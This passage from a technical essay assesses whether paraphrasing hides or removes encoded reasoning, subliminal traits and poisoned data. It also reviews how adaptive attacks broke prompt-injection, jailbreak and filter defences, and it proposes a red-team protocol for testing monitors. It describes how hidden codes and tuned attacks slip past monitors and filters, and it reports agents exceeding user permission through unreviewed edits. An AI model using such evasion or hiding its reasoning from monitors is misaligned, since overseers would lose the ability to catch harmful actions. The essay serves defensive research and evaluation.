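The formula also assumes that destroying a fifth of the link destroys a fifth of the benefit. A code that repeats each signal many times could lose most of the copies and still work, as Alice's message did when the paraphraser left only 20% of her word choices unchanged. The difference in accuracy would then be close to zero no matter how much the model relied on the code. Roger called the argument a rough sketch and acknowledged the related problem that a small part of the reasoning may provide most of the benefit.

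### What either result can mean

Anwar and colleagues object that both outcomes of the test are ambiguous. If the two trained models do equally well, there may have been no code, both models may have learned a code that survived paraphrasing, or the paraphraser may have removed a code that the base model could not have learned from so few examples. If the model trained on paraphrases does worse, the paraphraser may have removed a code, damaged legitimate reasoning, or produced text that is harder to learn from.

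To find out whether paraphrasing removes codes, they trained a model to hide one fact in summaries of loan applications and then to accept or reject each application based on its summary. The hidden fact determined the right decision, which the applicant's finances alone predicted only about 70% of the time. They tested six ways of hiding the fact against the mild and aggressive paraphrasers described earlier. The mild one used Roger's instructions, adapted for ordinary prose.

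| Where the model hid the fact | Correct decisions before paraphrasing | After mild paraphrasing | After aggressive paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting (two methods) | 100% | 100% and 96% | 61% and 74% |
| Wording (two methods) | 100% | 84% and 50% | 38% and 52% |
| Meaning (two methods) | 100% | 100% and 100% | 95% and 100% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the mild paraphraser fully removed only one of the six codes. The aggressive paraphraser disrupted all four codes that didn't depend on meaning, but it also damaged the summaries' content, so a fall in accuracy could have come from either the disrupted code or the damaged content. The steganographic gap, by contrast, was positive for all six codes.

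These results show that paraphrasing can fail, but they don't establish that it failed in Roger's experiment. Anwar and colleagues planted their codes deliberately, and they concede that codes that arise during reinforcement learning may be fainter and easier to destroy. Their paraphraser was an open-weight Qwen model, not Claude. Mathematical reasoning also offers fewer ways to hide information in its meaning than a loan summary does, although the order in which a solver tries approaches could still carry information.

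Roger had anticipated some of these problems and answered others in discussion. One critic suggested that a paraphraser might translate one code into another, such as by turning every numbered list into a bulleted one, and that a model trained on the result could learn the new code just as well. Roger replied that a standard style removes such distinctions and random variation blurs them, but agreed that it was unclear how completely this had happened. The 38% in the table may reflect partial translation, since a decoder that is wrong more often than chance is still picking up some signal.

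Another critic worried that Claude 3.5 Sonnet might share its successor's code and preserve it when paraphrasing. Roger thought this very unlikely but wanted to see other paraphrasers tried. It had been hard to get the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to paraphrase such long texts.

Roger also accepted that paraphrasing cannot remove a code carried by the meaning, and guessed that current models use such codes as little as they use codes in wording. This is the weakest of the replies, because the experiment provides no evidence about codes that survive paraphrasing. Roger raised the further complication that encoded reasoning might have helped the checkpoint discover good solutions during training, and a model that learns from the paraphrased solutions could inherit that benefit without the code.

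The result is better evidence against some people's prediction that models would develop a lot of hidden reasoning even under mild pressure to be brief, because English stores information inefficiently. Roger's checkpoint had a generous reasoning allowance and showed little sign of hidden reasoning. Roger suggested repeating the experiment with a smaller allowance, where a compact code would be more useful.

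### The test in Anthropic's system cards

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), which describes the model and its tests, reports that Anthropic repeated Roger's procedure with 11,000 mathematical transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4 paraphrased the transcripts, using new instructions that made it copy long passages less often. The two trained models performed about equally well on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

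Anthropic concludes that whatever the paraphraser removed did not meaningfully contribute to the model's performance. This is reasonable if the base model was able to learn a code from the transcripts. Anthropic then infers that people can probably understand most of the information the model uses in its mathematical reasoning. This inference also assumes that anything that survives paraphrasing is readable, which Anwar and colleagues' results give reason to doubt.

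The test also can't reliably detect a gap of one or two points, because it yields only 480 answers, from 16 attempts at each of the 30 questions in the two AIME papers for 2025. By Roger's reasoning, a gap of two points could mean that encoded reasoning contributes as much as ten points.

In April 2026, Anthropic ran the test on Claude Mythos Preview with 9,000 transcripts, the same paraphraser and an internal mathematics benchmark, and again found similar performance. Because the test is expensive, Anthropic used an earlier checkpoint of each model instead of the final version. It argues that encoded reasoning would emerge gradually and that most of the reinforcement learning had already happened by then.

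The Mythos Preview card cautions that even if the model does not encode its reasoning, it may leave out something a monitor needs to know. Paraphrasing cannot reveal what the model never wrote. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models the company has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

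Both tests used only mathematical problems that the model solved without tools. A model has little reason to conceal its reasoning on such problems, though it may have a reason to do so in other tasks, such as when it deletes a file. Training can accidentally create such a reason. A technical error made the reward depend partly on the content of the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training episodes, all of which involved a simulated user asking for long reports on topics related to misuse. Rewarding or penalizing the content of a model's reasoning could teach it to omit or disguise unwelcome thoughts, and a test on mathematics would probably not detect this.

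Anwar and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only leading developer to have publicly reported any test for encoded reasoning. The test is therefore a useful start, but the evidence is too weak to justify the section title in both cards, which begins "Ruling out encoded content".

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Paraphrased training data has produced quite different results in research on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated in 2025. As *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the setup, researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of cats, and collect its answers to questions unrelated to cats. They train a "student" model on these answers and then ask about its preferences. The student often acquires the teacher's trait. In one of the original experiments, the student developed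 a liking for owls even though its training data consisted only of numbers.

The effect is most consistent when teacher and student start from the same model. When Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o, the trait barely transferred. The numbers therefore seem to reflect small changes in how the teacher works, which a student built the same way can pick up, rather than a message about owls that any reader could decode.

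*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a more specific explanation. An instruction to love owls has roughly the same effect as adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. During training, the student learns a similar vector. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), an earlier study traced the transfer to a small set of "divergence tokens", which occur at the rare points where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. Excluding these tokens from training removed most of the transfer. Paraphrasing might do the same if it changed those tokens, but an ordinary paraphraser cannot identify them.

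A paraphraser can pass its own traits to a model trained on its output. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used a model that preferred a particular animal to paraphrase ordinary texts, then trained another copy of the model on the paraphrases. Filters and two automated judges checked that the paraphrases did not reveal the preference. The preference still passed to the second copy strongly for two of the five animals tested, weakly for two others and not significantly for one. The experiment used only one small model, GPT-4.1 nano, and no human checked whether the paraphrases were faithful. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found the same effect with a preference for tigers in a version of Llama 3.1.

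This does not directly affect a monitor that only reads paraphrases, because the student acquires the trait through training. But companies may later train a new monitor or agent on sanitized records. If the paraphraser and the new model are related, paraphrasing could introduce a new hidden signal even if it removed the original one.

### Phantom Transfer

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found a form of the effect that also works between unrelated models. The trait was a favourable attitude towards a chosen target, and it survived 11 defences that inspected, filtered or rewrote the training data. One defence used GPT-5.1-mini to paraphrase every answer. Another used a language model that was told exactly how the attack worked and which target to look for. The 11 seem to include randomly removing 10% of the examples as a control.

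To measure the trait, the researchers asked each trained model to name its favourite leader, country or religion in 50 differently worded questions and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on unaffected data almost never did. The figures without paraphrasing come from the control:

| Target | GPT-4.1, no paraphrasing | GPT-4.1, paraphrased data | GPT-4.1 mini, no paraphrasing | GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrased data |
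|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 44% | 66% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 60% | 78% | 24% |
| Stalin | 33% | 8% | 59% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 44% | 36% | 52% |

Paraphrasing reduced the average from 58% to 36%, removing more than a third of the effect, though Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal. It nearly eliminated GPT-4.1's preference for Stalin. Each percentage is based on only about 50 questions, so the apparent increase for the United Kingdom in GPT-4.1 mini may be chance. Paraphrasing weakened the transfer, but not reliably enough to serve as a defence.

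Only one other defence, a classifier trained on examples of the affected data, fully stopped the transfer for any target. It reduced GPT-4.1 mini's preference for Stalin to zero, but the other three preferences remained between 34% and 56%. A real defender would rarely have examples of the affected data.

Rewriting can miss signals in an answer's choice of content. In one example, an answer about things people forget to buy for a party listed ice, bin liners and extension cords. The paraphraser replaced "bin liners" with "trash bags", which removed a British expression, but it had to keep the same three items. Draganov and colleagues suspect that models learn to associate subtle patterns of wording and framing with particular subjects during their initial training, which would explain why the trait can pass between unrelated models. They have not identified these patterns.

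They recommend examining the trained model as well as the data. Asking the model directly about its preferences revealed that something was wrong in every test of the ordinary attack, but it also raised suspicion about an unaffected model 30% of the time. This worked much less well when the trait appeared only in certain contexts.

### How both results can be true

Roger's result and *Phantom Transfer* are compatible. Draganov and colleagues started with data they knew carried a trait and measured how much of the trait remained after paraphrasing, while Roger did not know whether Claude's reasoning contained a code. *Phantom Transfer* makes Roger's result less reassuring, because it shows that a hidden signal can survive a rewrite of every example and still affect a model trained on the rewritten data.

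The same data also offer some support for Roger's bound. Paraphrasing removed at least a quarter of the preference in six of the eight cases in the table, more than the 20% Roger assumed. If it weakened encoded reasoning as much, removing a bit over a third of the benefit, the 1.4-point difference would imply a total benefit of less than 4 points. This comparison is loose because a preference is different from a method of solving equations. The bound would not hold at all for codes carried by meaning, which paraphrasing barely affected in Anwar and colleagues' tests.

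The two kinds of signal also differ in how much information they must carry. A preference is the same in every example, so a student can learn it from faint traces across tens of thousands of texts. Suppose a biased teacher writes "large" instead of "big" 51% of the time, and an unbiased one 50%. No single text would show the difference, but over 50,000 such choices it would be 4.5 standard deviations. If a paraphraser keeps 20% of the choices and makes the rest at random, the difference falls to 0.9 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. But a hundred independent habits of the same strength, paraphrased in the same way, would together still be about 9 standard deviations from chance.

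Repetition helps encoded reasoning less, because encoded reasoning has to convey something new about each problem within a single solution. A paraphraser might therefore remove most encoded reasoning and still let a general preference through. However, repetition probably doesn't fully explain the results in *Phantom Transfer*. In one of the paper's experiments, the strength of the trait depended on the share of affected examples in the training data, not on their number.

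Researchers could test this account by inserting a code with a known benefit into mathematical solutions and then running Roger's whole procedure on them. If the model trained on the originals gained the benefit and the one trained on paraphrases did not, a null result on Claude's own reasoning would count as evidence against codes of that kind. If both models gained it, the null result would be only weak evidence. Training on solutions without a code, before and after paraphrasing, would show how much accuracy is lost because the paraphraser damages legitimate reasoning.

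Anwar and colleagues planted codes and measured what paraphrasing removed, but they did not train new models on the paraphrases. An experiment that also included this training would replace Roger's assumed 20% with a measured figure for each type of code, but only for codes that researchers had thought to plant.

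## How to test and place a preprocessing stage

A realistic test of a preprocessing stage needs a person or program to play an attacker who learns how the stage works and can keep changing a message until it gets through. Testing only with a code that researchers plant misses this, because the code doesn't adapt in response to the paraphraser.

### Why testers assume the attacker knows the stage

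In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Security engineers still judge systems on the assumption that the attacker knows the design but not the key. Attackers often do know the design of a preprocessing stage, because companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish details of their designs.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much secrecy helped one defence against prompt injection. The defence, MELON, runs an AI agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarize what the agent's tools returned. If both runs try the same action, the action probably came from a planted instruction. With Llama 3.3 as the agent, an automated attacker given no information about the second run succeeded in 76% of scenarios. An attacker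 given full details of MELON succeeded in 95%, mainly by finding instructions that took effect in only one of the two runs. Secrecy therefore reduced the attack success rate by 19 percentage points, but MELON's designers had already published how it works.

### Thirteen image defences

Almost no designers of image defences tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did in 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* still broke all 13 of the defences it re-examined, which came from leading conferences and covered a range of ideas. The designers of 12 accepted that the attacks worked, and the designers of the other did not reply.

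The re-evaluation needed no new techniques. Designers had often tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting it. Many had also left part of the defence out of the attack. The researchers recommend attacking the complete system, "especially pre-processing functions". Seven of their 13 cases illustrate this. They also advise starting with the simplest attack that could work, because it is easier to see why a simple attack failed.

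Another common fault was in the score that guides an attack. An attack program makes a change, checks whether the score has improved, and continues from there. In five of the cases, the score did not track success, so a program could reach the best possible score and still fail to fool the classifier. Designers therefore learned nothing about their defence when such an attack failed.

The researchers concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences. Five years later, general-purpose search programs had become much better, though people could still outperform them.

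### Twelve language-model defences

Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in October 2025. Three relied on carefully worded prompts and three on training the model against known attacks. Four were filter models that classify text as safe or unsafe, and two, including MELON, ran hidden checks. None of the 12 paraphrased or normalized its input, so most of the results apply to preprocessing only by analogy. The filter results are more relevant, since filters determine which text gets through.

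All the attacks repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores them against the defended system, keeps the most promising ones and uses them to write the next batch. The researchers ran this loop in four ways:

- A gradient search calculates which token changes should help. They used it against only one defence because such searches are still unreliable on text.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write better attacks. The model received the method section of each defence's paper and made 160 attempts at each task.
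- An evolutionary search has one language model rewrite the best earlier attempts while another rates the results from 1 to 10.
- More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes, watching the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt.

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against a defence that optimizes the system prompt and 100% of the time against one that trains the model to interrupt harmful answers.

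For prompt injection, the researchers used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks such as answering email. An evolutionary attack counted as successful if any of up to 800 attempts worked. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent:

| Defence | Static attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median attempts before a success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
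| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

Spotlighting marks off part of the text with special symbols, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. In their headline comparison, Nasr and colleagues report success rates as low as 1% for static attacks on these two defenses and above 95% for adaptive attacks. The 1% comes from Spotlighting on a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist injection, where the adaptive attack reached 99%.

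The contrast is weaker for GPT-5 Mini. The static attack never succeeded against it, with either defence or with none, so a static test would have given the protected and unprotected agents the same perfect score. The adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time with no defence, 69% with Prompt Sandwiching and 47% with Spotlighting.

### What happened to the filters

The attacker saw each filter's verdict and confidence score. PromptGuard barely changed the outcome, and Model Armor and Protect AI did little better. Many of the successful attack texts read like ordinary office notes with an extra task added. A filter can't flag such notes without also flagging many legitimate ones.

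PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, down from 74%. Some of its resistance may come from blocking more input of every kind. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if it were tuned to an acceptable false positive rate.

Protect AI's filter sometimes misclassified the secret the attacker wanted to steal as an attack and deleted it, which made the theft impossible. The researchers excluded those tasks from the filter's attack success rate. Including them would have counted the deletion of the user's data as a successful defense.

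Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. They found that combining several filters did not solve the underlying problem.

### People and programs

The competition and the evolutionary search shared 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in every one. The comparison favours the people, since hundreds of them could try each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, one succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

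Most individual submissions failed. In one scenario, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4% when Gemini 2.5 Pro was reasoning before it acted. That is a large improvement against an attacker with one attempt, but an attacker with 500 independent attempts at 0.4% each would still have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A report on a defence should therefore give the success rate both per submission and per scenario.

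### The unlimited budget

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power. They wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, regardless of how hard it was to break. In their view, a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary AI chips is not secure in the way a good cipher is.

This assumption supports the claim that successful attacks exist and that known methods can find them. It doesn't show that a particular attacker would make the effort to find one, and it can't be used to rank the defences, which the researchers tested on different benchmarks.

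The evolutionary search needed few attempts. It usually stopped improving after 100 to 200, and the median number needed for a success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the defence and the agent's model. These medians exclude scenarios where the search failed, so they understate how much a good defence slows an attacker.

The attacker's feedback was more generous than its search budget. Someone who plants instructions on a web page usually can't see a filter's confidence score or read the agent's reasoning. But they may be able to practise on a private copy, since three of the four filters were public. Limits on retries help only if the attacker has to practise on the live system. If every failed attempt had counted as a block, a limit of 20 blocks, like auto mode's, would have ended more than half of the successful searches against PIGuard before they succeeded.

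### A test protocol

A company that wants to paraphrase a coding agent's messages before its monitor reads them could test the idea in six steps:

1. Fix the harm and the attacker's access. "The agent uploads an access key to an outside site" is a usable definition of success, and "the agent behaves badly" is not. State what the attacker knows in advance and sees after each attempt, which may be a score, a bare verdict or nothing.
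2. Attack the whole pipeline. Send every attempt through the real cleaning steps, router, monitor and agent, and count a success only when the harm happens. Check that the attacks work with the stage and monitor switched off. If the stage makes random choices, repeat each attempt.
3. Compare the monitor alone, the stage plus the monitor, and both readings together. Adjust the thresholds until all three arrangements flag the same share of the same harmless messages. Then optimize a new attack against each arrangement, because an attack built for one is static for the others.
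4. Vary the attacker's budget. Report success after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, and restart the search several times, since one run may get stuck where another succeeds.
5. Check that the rewrites keep the facts. Before rewriting, list whatever the verdict depends on, such as amounts, destinations, permissions and the word "not". Have a person or another model look for each item in the rewrite. Read every case in which the monitor catches the original and misses the rewrite.
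6. Make the stage fail. Give it empty, damaged and overlong messages, stop it halfway, and delay it past its time limit. Count a success for the attacker whenever the agent carries out the harmful action because no valid verdict arrived. If the system fails closed, count the harmless work that it stops as false positives.

Equal false positive rates matter because any monitor can catch more harmful messages by flagging more messages overall. In the earlier example, the monitor caught 85 of 100 harmful messages with the stage, up from 80 without it. If the stage also raised the false positive rate from 1% to 3%, the engineers might have caught as many by lowering the original monitor's threshold. They need plenty of harmless messages to set thresholds accurately. A monitor with a true false positive rate of 1% will flag about 100 of 10,000 harmless messages, but chance could make that 80 or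 120.

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, applied several of these steps to a language model with one classifier on its input and another on its output. They set the thresholds so that every pipeline refused 15% of harmless requests. This favoured the defence, since most real services could not refuse that many. Against their best classifiers, three standard attacks never obtained an answer to a set of clearly dangerous requests, but an attack that dealt with the components one at a time succeeded 71% of the time. The attacker could tell from each refusal which component had refused, so developers have a reason to make all refusals look alike. A version of the attack prepared on a substitute pipeline, without access to the real one, still succeeded 33% of the time.

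The budget step keeps testers from stopping too soon. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, including Data Sentinel, which checks whether a text makes a model forget a secret word it was told to repeat. The reinforcement learning attacker failed almost completely at first, then found a few attempts that partly worked and quickly improved them until it broke the defence. Testers who stopped in the early rounds would have reported that the defence was strong.

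Testers also have to check attacks that appear to succeed. When Nasr and colleagues rewarded an attacker for getting a model to output a target phrase, the attacker learned to repeat the phrase many times, which raised its score without revealing anything about the defence. The researchers checked every reported attack by hand. Testers can also make the opposite error and mistake a failed attack for a strong defence. An attacker who knows more should never do worse, so when Jain and colleagues' adaptive suffixes did worse against retokenization than the ordinary ones, the attack was at fault.

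### What zero successes prove

Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n*

With 720 independent failures, the bound is about 0.4%. Testers would need about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%.

Trajectory Labs ran each of its 72 scenarios ten times, so its 720 failed attacks on auto mode were not independent. Repeating a scenario shows whether the agent's random choices change the outcome, but it doesn't test a new attack idea. If each scenario either nearly always works or nearly always fails, the test effectively has 72 trials, and the upper bound on the attack success rate rises to about 4%.

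Both bounds apply only to attacks drawn from the same collection as those in the test. The test attacks were static, but real attackers choose attacks that work.

The same 72 scenarios were more informative about OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic reports that 19.03% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in full-access mode and 5.83% when OpenAI's automatic reviewer checked its actions, so the reviewer stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The same calculation isn't possible for auto mode, because the attacks almost never succeeded against the Claude models even without it. The ranking of the two companies' products is also less certain than it looks from these figures, because Trajectory Labs replaced both companies' browser tools, including any built-in safeguards, with its own tools, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published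 the results.

The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger later succeeded in up to 80% of attempts with an attack aimed at auto mode. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, notes that the sample was small. Rehberger's result is consistent with the commissioned test, because that test estimated how often a fixed collection of attacks would work and his attack came from outside that collection.

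Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic a harder test. It inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, shared a set of successful ones with Anthropic, and held others back. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% includes attacks Anthropic had already seen, so the rate for new attacks may be higher.

Auto mode can also miss dangerous actions when nobody is attacking it. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 128 tasks that were deliberately unclear about how far the agent could go, for example about which files a cleanup should cover. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's permission, compared with the 17% that Anthropic had reported for real overeager actions. The tasks were unusually ambiguous, so the 81.0% isn't an estimate for ordinary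 use. Anthropic also gave the classifier more context months after the test.

The routing step explains part of the result. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without review. Agents often used such edits to do what they would otherwise have done with a command that the classifier checks. Among the 160 actions that reached it, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the unreviewed edits, and improving it would not catch them.

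### Reading both versions

In the 100-message example, a monitor can read the original and the rewrite separately and raise an alarm if either looks harmful. This catches 90 messages, five more than reading the rewrite alone.

If each reading wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, the two together flag between 1% (if they always flag the same messages) and 2% (if they never do). On ten million harmless messages, the second reading could add up to 100,000 false alarms. To compare the pair fairly with a single reading at 1%, engineers could allow each reading in the pair 0.5%, but the stricter thresholds would lose some of the 90 catches. The second reading is worth adding only if the pair still catches more than the better single reading when both are held to 1%.

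If the thresholds are unchanged, the pair still catches everything the original monitor would have caught, even against an adaptive attacker. However, it may still be easy to find a message that passes both.

Feature squeezing, an image defence from 2017, tested a similar idea. It runs a classifier on three versions of a picture: the original, one with fewer colour levels, and one with each pixel replaced by the median of its neighbours. Removing colour levels should erase small changes to many pixels, while the median should erase large changes to a few. The classifier gives each version a list of probabilities, one per label. The detector adds up the differences between each pair of lists and flags the picture if the largest total exceeds a threshold. Its reported accuracy was 99.74% against static attacks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

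In the same year, He, Wei and colleagues, in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked each squeezing step and then the combination. They succeeded on every picture they tried, so the useful measure is how much they had to change it. The figures are average Euclidean distances:

| | No defence | Fewer colours | Median smoothing | Combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 1.57 | 4.76 |
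| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.60 |

On MNIST, the combined detector did force larger changes. A distance of 4.76 is equivalent to turning about 23 of a digit's 784 pixels from black to white, compared with about two for the undefended classifier. Most of that increase came from reducing the colours, and the combination raised the distance by only another 23%.

On CIFAR-10, attacked pictures produced smaller differences between the versions than ordinary pictures, averaging 0.168 compared with 0.225, so lowering the threshold would have flagged ordinary pictures first. Fooling the combined detector also took smaller changes to the picture than fooling the colour step alone. A picture that passes the combined detector generally has to fool the colour step too, so the earlier attack on that step was probably not the strongest possible.

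Feature squeezing flags a message when the results for its two versions disagree, whereas reading both versions flags it if either looks harmful. If the monitor answers only "allow" or "block", comparing the results adds nothing, because every disagreement already includes a "block". Comparison can help if the monitor gives scores. With a threshold of 0.5, a message might score 0.1 in the original and 0.4 after rewriting, so both versions would pass, but the jump could be a warning. Judging by He and colleagues' attack, someone who knows about the comparison would send a message that scores low both times.

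### Why weak defences don't add up

Warren He and colleagues also tested the rule of raising an alarm if any detector flags an input, using three detectors of adversarial examples that were not designed to work together. On CIFAR-10, the average change needed to fool the classifier and all three detectors was 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the classifier alone. Both changes were too small for people to see.

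To test their suspicion that one attack often works on several detectors, the researchers built attacks against one detector and tried them on the others. Attacks on either of the two stronger detectors fooled the other about half the time (43% and 51%) and fooled the weakest detector more than 90% of the time. Attacks on the weakest fooled the stronger two only about a fifth of the time. An attacker could therefore concentrate on the strong detectors and get past the weak one with little extra effort.

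Errors on the original and the rewrite may overlap even more, because the same monitor usually reads both. A good paraphrase keeps a persuasive excuse, and an excuse that gets past the monitor once will probably get past it again in other words. The second reading should help most when the two versions fail for different reasons. For example, the monitor may miss a request in an unusual encoding when it reads the original, and miss a detail that the paraphraser softened when it reads the rewrite. Engineers can check for overlap by adapting the comparison of attacks across detectors. They can optimize attacks against the original reading only and count how many also pass the second. If nearly all do, the second reading adds computation and false alarms but little protection.

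### Choosing the placement

An in-line stage suits cases where the system can work from the cleaned version, since the monitor and the system then read the same thing. It is strongest when the system needs only a short list of possible inputs. Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied robots that follow written instructions. By changing a few characters, they could make a robot put a bowl on a plate when the instruction still appeared to say "stove". They then tried several cleaning steps in front of one of the robot models:

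| In-line cleaning step | Attack success rate | Ordinary performance kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 100% |
| Unicode normalization | 92.4% | 99.7% |
| Whitespace normalization | 83.7% | 99.4% |
| Removing punctuation | 58.3% | 98.6% |
| Spelling correction | 31.8% | 96.9% |
| Replacing the instruction with the nearest approved command | 7.4% | 94.2% |

These figures seem to come from instructions that the attacker found without the cleaning steps. An attacker who knew about the spelling corrector might look for words that it corrects wrongly. Replacing the whole instruction with an approved command protects better against such an attacker, because the robot can only receive commands from the approved list. At worst, it receives the wrong one, which could still do damage if the list includes dangerous commands. A general assistant can't use this method, since nobody can list everything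 its users may ask for.

Summaries, redaction and paraphrases usually have to be applied only to the monitor's input. Having the monitor also read the original protects against whatever the stage loses, but the two readings should be separate runs. If one run receives both versions, a persuasive excuse in the original can influence its verdict on everything, and the monitor is no longer guaranteed to catch whatever either reading would have caught alone.

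Auto mode might benefit from this arrangement. When Anthropic tested whether to strip the transcript, it compared a single reading of the full transcript with a single reading of the stripped one. If the monitor read both versions separately and either reading could raise an alarm, an excuse in the full transcript couldn't cancel an alarm from the stripped one. The full reading might also catch cases that depend on information in a tool result, such as who owns a computing job. However, there would be more false positives, and each action would take longer and cost more to check.

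Auto mode also uses two checks, but it blocks an action only if both the quick filter and the slower check flag it. This reduces false positives, but an attacker who evades either check gets through. In the 100-message example, requiring both readings to flag a message would catch only 75 messages, fewer than either reading alone. The rule makes sense when false positives are the main problem and the agent is honest. Against an adversary, it is likely to be weaker than the better of the two checks alone.

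If reading every original is impractical, the monitor can read a random sample. This does little against a single irreversible act, such as leaking a key, because the sample will probably miss it. It works better against an attacker who needs many successes. If a click farm sends 200 requests and the monitor reads 5% of the originals, the chance that it reads none of them is about one in 28,000. The attacker must not be able to tell which messages are in the sample, or they will put the harmful requests in the other 95%.
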